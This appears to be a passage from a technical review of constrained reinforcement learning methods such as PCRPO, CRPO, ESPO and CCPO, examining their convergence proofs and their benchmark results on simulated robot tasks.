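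As in CRPO, π̂ is drawn at random from the policies seen during training, because the argument concerns an average. A policy's weight in the draw is 1 if it received a reward-only update, 0 if it received a cost-only update, and the update's weight on g_r if it received a joint update. In practice the algorithm returns the last policy, which might have weight 0 in the draw because its cost is above the band.

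The second inequality compares the returned policy's cost with that of π*, but the appendix proves a bound on how far the returned policy's cost exceeds the limit b. The two are equivalent when the cost of π* equals b, as it usually does in these problems. If the cost of π* is below b, the stated inequality is stronger than the one proved.

The theorem covers a different band from the one PCRPO used on SafetyWalker. The proof sets h⁻ to zero, so joint updates happen only when cost is above the limit. Joint updates below the limit would keep reducing cost even when comparison with π* doesn't justify it, and the proof would need an extra term to account for this. The proof also makes h⁺ shrink in proportion to 1/√T, whereas on SafetyWalker it started at 5.

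A walking robot has continuous states and a neural-network policy, so |S| is infinite and the bound is of no use. The bound can be loose even in small problems. With 100 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, and ignoring the hidden factors, it is √(5 × 10⁸ / T). If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing until T passes 50,000. Such theorems are more useful for showing how error scales with T than for predicting the outcome of a training run.

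There is also a gap in the proof. It writes each projected update as a weighted sum of the original gradients, y_r g_r + y_c g_c, and in its last step assumes that y_r + y_c is at most 2. In the running example, (0.18, 1.74) equals 2.5g_r + 0.58g_c, and the weights sum to 3.08. With PCRPO's equal weights the general formula is

y_r + y_c = 1 + ½|cos φ|(‖g_c‖/‖g_r‖ + ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖)

which has no upper bound as the gradients become more unequal. The theorem therefore needs at least an assumption that caps the ratio of their lengths, and its constants would depend on the cap. A smaller slip, treating cos φ as positive under conflict, does no harm because the formula that uses it also lacks a minus sign.

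Gu, Shi and colleagues prove separately that ESPO can avoid oscillation. Once the cost is at or below b + h⁺, a small enough step size and a suitable choice of weights keep it there. The proof shows that suitable weights exist by putting all the weight on cost in the joint update. This result does not cover PCRPO, whose weights are fixed at one half. The convergence proof uses a weight of at least one half on reward, so the paper has not shown that one choice of weights achieves both results.

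### Guaranteeing both objectives at once

Hao and colleagues make the same criticism of PCRPO's own theorems, writing that PCRPO "certifies only the summed objective". Their algorithm, cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO), uses the inverse-length weights described earlier, which give the step (0.3, 0.9) in the running example.

CCPO's update vector has an inner product of 0.3 with g_r and a squared length of 0.9, so reward is certain to rise for η below 2 × 0.3/(0.9L), or about 0.67/L. The corresponding limit for PCRPO was 0.12/L. Comparing values of η somewhat overstates CCPO's advantage, because its update vector is shorter. Measured by distance moved in parameter space, the limit is about 0.63/L for CCPO, three times PCRPO's 0.21/L.

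Theorem 2 in Hao and colleagues extends this to every pair of conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposed. If L_r and L_c are the smoothness constants of the two objectives, one step improves both whenever

η < min(1/(2L_r), 1/(2L_c))

The weights make this possible by giving the two projected gradients equal length. Write A and B for the lengths of g_r and g_c. Each weighted projection then has length AB sin φ/(A + B), so their sum is at most twice as long, and its inner product with g_r is A²B sin²φ/(A + B). By the smoothness inequality, reward is sure to rise for any η below (A + B)/(2L_r B), which is always more than 1/(2L_r), however long the cost gradient is. The factor sin²φ cancels from this bound, so a wide angle reduces the size of the improvement but not the step size allowed. The same argument with A and B exchanged covers the other objective.

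The proof uses only the smoothness of CCPO's learned risk measure, so the same weights would give PCRPO's joint step the same guarantee for V_r and V_c. The guarantee would apply to plain gradients. A natural-gradient version would need the projection that uses F.

The theorem assumes exact gradients. For estimates from sampled runs, Hao and colleagues assume that the estimated gradients approach the true ones as the evaluation and sampling errors vanish. This assumption connects the algorithm to the theory in the limit, but it doesn't establish how much data one update needs. CCPO also falls back to the risk gradient when the two gradients are almost opposed, with no guarantee that reward won't fall.

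Their Theorem 3 covers a sequence of steps. It assumes exact gradients, a small enough step size and a risk gradient that stays large whenever risk is well above its minimum. Under these assumptions, CCPO brings risk close to that minimum in a finite number of iterations and keeps it there. It then reaches a policy at which the reward gradient is either small or almost exactly opposed by the risk gradient. This guarantee is for an algorithm that puts safety first, with no allowance for risk. A CMDP with a limit of 40 allows the robot to use all 40 speeding steps if they earn reward, and Theorem 3 does not show that CCPO would find the best policy that does so.

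## How does PCRPO compare with CRPO and Lagrangian methods in tests?

In the original paper's tests, PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO and controlled cost better. It also stayed within its cost limit where PPO-Lagrangian, a common Lagrangian method, did not. Later papers that share authors with PCRPO partly support its advantage over CRPO. Whether it controls cost better than a Lagrangian method depends heavily on which method is used and how strict the limit is.

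### The two test beds

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety-MuJoCo, a set of eight robot tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Most of its costs measure effort. The cost at each step is proportional to the sum of the robot's squared actions, which is roughly how hard it drives its joints. SafetyWalker uses this kind of cost, so its limit of 40 applies to effort rather than to speeding steps, as in the invented examples above. SafetyHopper and SafetyHumanoid add a cost of 1 for each step in which the robot is outside a healthy posture, for instance after a fall. SafetyHumanoidStandup rewards a humanoid for the height it reaches, and its cost combines effort and the forces on the humanoid's body. The paper describes the benchmark as limiting velocity too, but no cost formula in its appendix contains an explicit speed limit.

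The second set of tests used the velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of environments for safe reinforcement learning. In these tasks, each speeding step adds a cost of 1. The tests were run with OmniSafe, a library of ready-made algorithms.

The PCRPO paper doesn't include Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, in which a robot reaches goals or presses buttons among obstacles. These appear to be harder than the velocity tasks. OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, covers 14 tasks at a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeds that limit on five of the eight navigation tasks and one of the six velocity tasks.

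### The comparison with CRPO

The original paper has results for five tasks, with these settings:

| Task | Cost limit | h⁺ | h⁻ | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyWalker | 40 | 5 | −5 | CRPO |
| SafetyHumanoidStandup | 1,200 | 300 | −300 | CRPO |
| SafetyHopperVelocity | 25 | 0 | −9 | PPO-Lagrangian, CUP, PCPO |
| SafetyAntVelocity | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | PPO-Lagrangian, CUP, PCPO |
| SafetySwimmerVelocity | 3.5 | 0 | −∞ | PPO-Lagrangian, CUP, PCPO |

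The appendix prints the last value as plus infinity, which must be a mistake because h⁻ is never positive. It also lists settings for SafetyReacher, but the paper reports no results for that task.

On SafetyWalker and SafetyHumanoidStandup, each algorithm trained on reward alone for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so its policy probably exceeded the cost limit when safety training began. While the cost is above the slack band, PCRPO and CRPO take the same kind of step, so any advantage for PCRPO can only appear once the cost is near the limit.

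Gu, Sel and colleagues report that PCRPO did better than CRPO on reward and cost in both tasks. They present the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, and do not state how many random seeds they used. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, and comparing runs with different seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Without that information, the size of PCRPO's advantage is uncertain.

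### Which part of PCRPO helps?

PCRPO differs from CRPO in two ways, the slack band and the projection. The authors varied the band on SafetyWalker, again with a limit of 40:

| Variant | h⁺ | h⁻ | Slack during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2SR | ∞ | 0 | fixed |
| 3SR-G | 20 | 0 | shrinks |
| 4S-F | 20 | −20 | fixed |
| 4S-G | 20 | −20 | shrinks |

The paper reports that all four balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. The cost converged to the band's boundary when the band was fixed. When the band shrank, the cost converged to the limit itself and reward remained good. Both results fit the earlier prediction that the cost settles near the band's lower edge.

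The 4S-G cost settles at 40, which suggests that the slack came closer to zero than the printed rule allows. Under that rule, about 37% of the slack would remain at the end of training, putting the lower edge near 32.6.

The variants are not fully comparable, because 2SR had a KL limit of 0.05 for its joint updates and the other three had 0.01. Their slack of 20 is also four times the value in the main SafetyWalker test.

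A second experiment, on SafetyHumanoidStandup, compared PCRPO with SCRPO, a variant that replaces PCRPO's projection with what the paper describes as PCGrad's rule. The paper's formula for SCRPO projects only the cost gradient. PCRPO did better on both reward and cost, which is plausible, since an unprojected reward gradient can still raise the cost if it is much longer than the cost gradient. But the formula reflects the misreading of PCGrad noted earlier. If the experiment used that formula, it shows that projecting both gradients works better than projecting one. If it used PCGrad's actual algorithm, whose direction matches PCRPO's, the difference must have another source, such as noise.

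The paper does not test a version of PCRPO that keeps the slack band but averages the two gradients without projection, so it is unclear how much of the gain over CRPO comes from gradient surgery rather than from the band.

### The comparison with Lagrangian methods

On the velocity tasks, PCRPO was compared with three algorithms from OmniSafe. PPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Constrained update projection (CUP) takes a step that improves reward, then uses a multiplier to find a nearby policy that meets the limit. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) also starts with a step that improves reward, but corrects it geometrically, with no multiplier to train. The PCRPO paper classifies all three as primal-dual methods.

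Every algorithm ran for 10 million training steps. PCRPO and PCPO used a learning rate of 0.001, and PPO-Lagrangian and CUP used 0.0003. The Lagrange multipliers started at 0.001 and had a learning rate of 0.035.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the authors report that PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed safe, while PPO-Lagrangian and CUP had difficulty staying within the safety limit. On Ant, a four-legged robot, PCRPO stayed safe with a reward comparable to the others. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP exceeded the limit, and PCPO stayed within it but earned less reward. The paper again presents these results as curves and does not state the number of seeds.

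The limit on Ant was 0.5, which allows one speeding step in every two runs. OmniSafe reports its results at a limit of 25, fifty times as high. At that limit its Lagrangian methods work well on Ant:

| Algorithm | Ant reward | Ant cost | Hopper reward | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,262 | 12.1 | 962 | 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,042 | 19.5 | 1,392 | 11.2 |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 3,213 | 14.3 | 1,713 | 9.0 |
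| CUP | 3,216 | 18.3 | 1,716 | 7.5 |
| PCPO | 2,257 | 10.4 | 1,551 | 15.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 12 on Ant is consistent with the failure reported in the PCRPO paper, since 12 is safe under a limit of 25 but far too high under 0.5. The standard deviation of that cost is 6.6, which is 13 times the stricter limit. A designer may well want a limit of 0.5, so the test is legitimate. It shows that PPO-Lagrangian fails at a very strict limit with settings that OmniSafe's developers had published for a loose one.

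The PCRPO paper argues that OmniSafe's developers had already fine-tuned the competing algorithms, so the comparison may show them at their best. This is reasonable for Hopper, where the developers and the paper both used a limit of 25, but not for Ant or Swimmer. PCRPO's slack was set separately for each task. The slack band was symmetric on Ant, extended only downward on Hopper and had no lower edge on Swimmer. The paper does not explain how these values were chosen. It lists not having to tune multipliers as an advantage of PCRPO, but the slack values seem to have taken some tuning too.

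Hopper is therefore the fairer test, but OmniSafe's figures for it are harder to reconcile with the PCRPO paper. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and PCPO all average well under the cost limit. The discrepancy may arise because OmniSafe evaluated policies after training, whereas a learning curve also includes violations during training. PPO-Lagrangian's results also vary widely on this task, with a standard deviation of 753 in reward and 19 in cost, so a few unlucky seeds could make it look unsafe. CUP is much steadier, with standard deviations of 6 in reward and 5.5 in cost, so its reported trouble with safety is harder to explain.

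In an additional test, all four algorithms had a learning rate of 0.001 with no decay. PCRPO did best on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, and the paper presents this as evidence of a large advantage. But 0.001 was already PCRPO's own setting and more than three times the normal rate for PPO-Lagrangian and CUP. The change also affects the algorithms differently, because the learning rate scales the policy's steps in PPO-Lagrangian and CUP, while the KL limit does so in PCRPO.

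The choice of baselines also affects the comparison. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian has the lowest reward of the constrained algorithms in OmniSafe's table, although CUP has the highest. The PCRPO paper leaves out the PID Lagrangian methods, which Stooke and colleagues designed to damp the oscillation that the paper criticizes. The PPO-based PID method earns a reward of 1,713 on Hopper with a safety cost of 9, far better than plain PPO-Lagrangian.

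The paper also omits TRPO-Lagrangian, which would have been a more informative baseline than PPO-Lagrangian or CUP. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) takes natural-gradient steps under a KL limit, as PCRPO does, so comparing PCRPO with TRPO-Lagrangian would isolate the effect of replacing the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP also differ from PCRPO in their optimizers.

No test in the paper includes PCRPO, CRPO and a Lagrangian method together. CRPO appears only in the Safety-MuJoCo tests, and the other baselines appear only in the velocity tasks. The authors treated CRPO as the stronger baseline because it had beaten a Lagrangian method in earlier work. However, Gu and colleagues write in the later ESPO paper that PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian generally perform better than CRPO.

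### Later tests that share authors with PCRPO

That later paper, which shares four authors with PCRPO, compares ESPO with PCRPO and CRPO on Safety-MuJoCo. ESPO used 5.7 million samples on SafetyReacher, 6.2 million on SafetyWalker and 5.1 million on SafetyHumanoidStandup. PCRPO and CRPO used 8 million on each task.

The 8 million samples came from a fixed run of 500 updates with 16,000 samples each, so the figure does not measure how much data PCRPO needed to reach a given score. ESPO also ran for 500 updates but collected up to half as many samples when the gradients did not conflict. Using fewer samples is an advantage only if the resulting policies are as good, and the reported curves, from at least three seeds, indicate that they are. On SafetyHumanoidStandup, ESPO's reward was higher than CRPO's and comparable to PCRPO's, which supports the original ranking of PCRPO above CRPO.

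PCRPO did less well on SafetyReacher and SafetyWalker, where it earned less reward than ESPO and, like CRPO, had trouble staying safe during training. The slack settings may partly explain the SafetyWalker results. The ESPO paper lists an infinite h⁺ and an h⁻ of zero for that task. If PCRPO used the same values, it never took a cost-only step. This explanation doesn't work for SafetyReacher, where the listed settings are cautious, with h⁺ at zero and no lower limit on the slack.

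The same paper has the most direct evidence that a slack band reduces cost-only updates. On SafetyHumanoidStandup, CRPO used 322 of its 500 updates to reduce cost alone. ESPO used only 3 that way, along with 199 joint updates and 298 reward updates. The paper doesn't give a count for PCRPO, and the band was wide. With a cost limit of 1,400 and an h⁺ of 300, ESPO made cost-only updates only when the cost exceeded 1,700.

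*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for training under disturbances, tested PCRPO and CRPO on a walking robot. Gu and Jin co-wrote both this paper and the PCRPO paper. The tests added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3, to either the robot's actions or the costs it observed. CRPO's performance fell quickly, and PCRPO held up better. Noise in the robot's observations of its own state reduced the reward of both algorithms.

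The slack band may explain the result for noisy costs. Over a run of 1,000 steps, independent noise of 0.3 per step adds an error of about 9.5 to the total. Averaging 16 runs reduces this to about 2.4, so a cost near 40 would seldom leave a band from 35 to 45. PCRPO also did better with disturbances than without them. The authors suggest that some noise during training is beneficial, but with three seeds per algorithm, the difference could also be due to chance.

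### An independent reimplementation

*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) shares no author with PCRPO. Its method, also called LOCU, handles several cost limits at once by computing a single step from the gradients of the reward and all the relevant costs. Lim and Yoo wanted PCRPO as a baseline but knew of no official public implementation, so they wrote their own from the published description and settings. The PCRPO and ESPO papers both link to the same repository for the Safety-MuJoCo benchmark.

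Each of their tests has two or more constraints, whereas every comparison in the PCRPO paper had only one. In one group of tasks, a ball, car or drone follows a circle while staying within a boundary and a speed limit. In another, the two-legged robot Cassie and the four-legged Laikago follow velocity commands while meeting limits on balance, height and the timing of their footsteps. The results are averages over five seeds.

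PCRPO did not converge reliably on Cassie or Laikago, while LOCU met all three limits. Lim and Yoo suggest that PCRPO needs further stabilization when several constraints interact and their costs differ in scale. But on these robots they set the upper edge of the band at the limit itself, and training began with several limits already broken. PCRPO would then have spent its early training on cost-only steps for one constraint at a time, exactly as CRPO does. The failure may be due more to this shared rule than to PCRPO's projection.

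The paper shows each method's reward and cost in bar charts and gives numbers for the baselines only as a group. LOCU lost about 21% of its reward when the limits left little room for a safe policy or when the constraints overlapped strongly. The baselines lost 26–49% in the first case and 13–32% in the second, with frequent constraint violations.

The tests also included PID Lagrangian methods, which the original comparison lacked. The versions based on PPO failed to follow the circle reliably, and Lim and Yoo dropped them from the later experiments but kept the TRPO versions. As the limits tightened, Lagrangian methods could keep more reward, but they obeyed the limits less consistently. Methods such as PCRPO and CRPO spent longer returning within the limits before they improved reward.

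Lim and Yoo also tried 30 combinations of the three PID coefficients, using PPO and a technique that reshapes the constraint gradients. Only a narrow range kept the cost fairly stable near its limit. This supports the claim in the PCRPO paper that multipliers are hard to tune, at least with several constraints.

Run time is the only result the paper prints for each method. With two constraints on the ball task, PCRPO took 17 minutes and 30 seconds, CRPO 17:23 and TRPO with a PID Lagrangian 16:27. With nine constraints, the times were 23:00, 22:53 and 17:05. Projection therefore added only seven seconds to CRPO's run time in each test, while the Lagrangian method was faster than both, especially with nine constraints.
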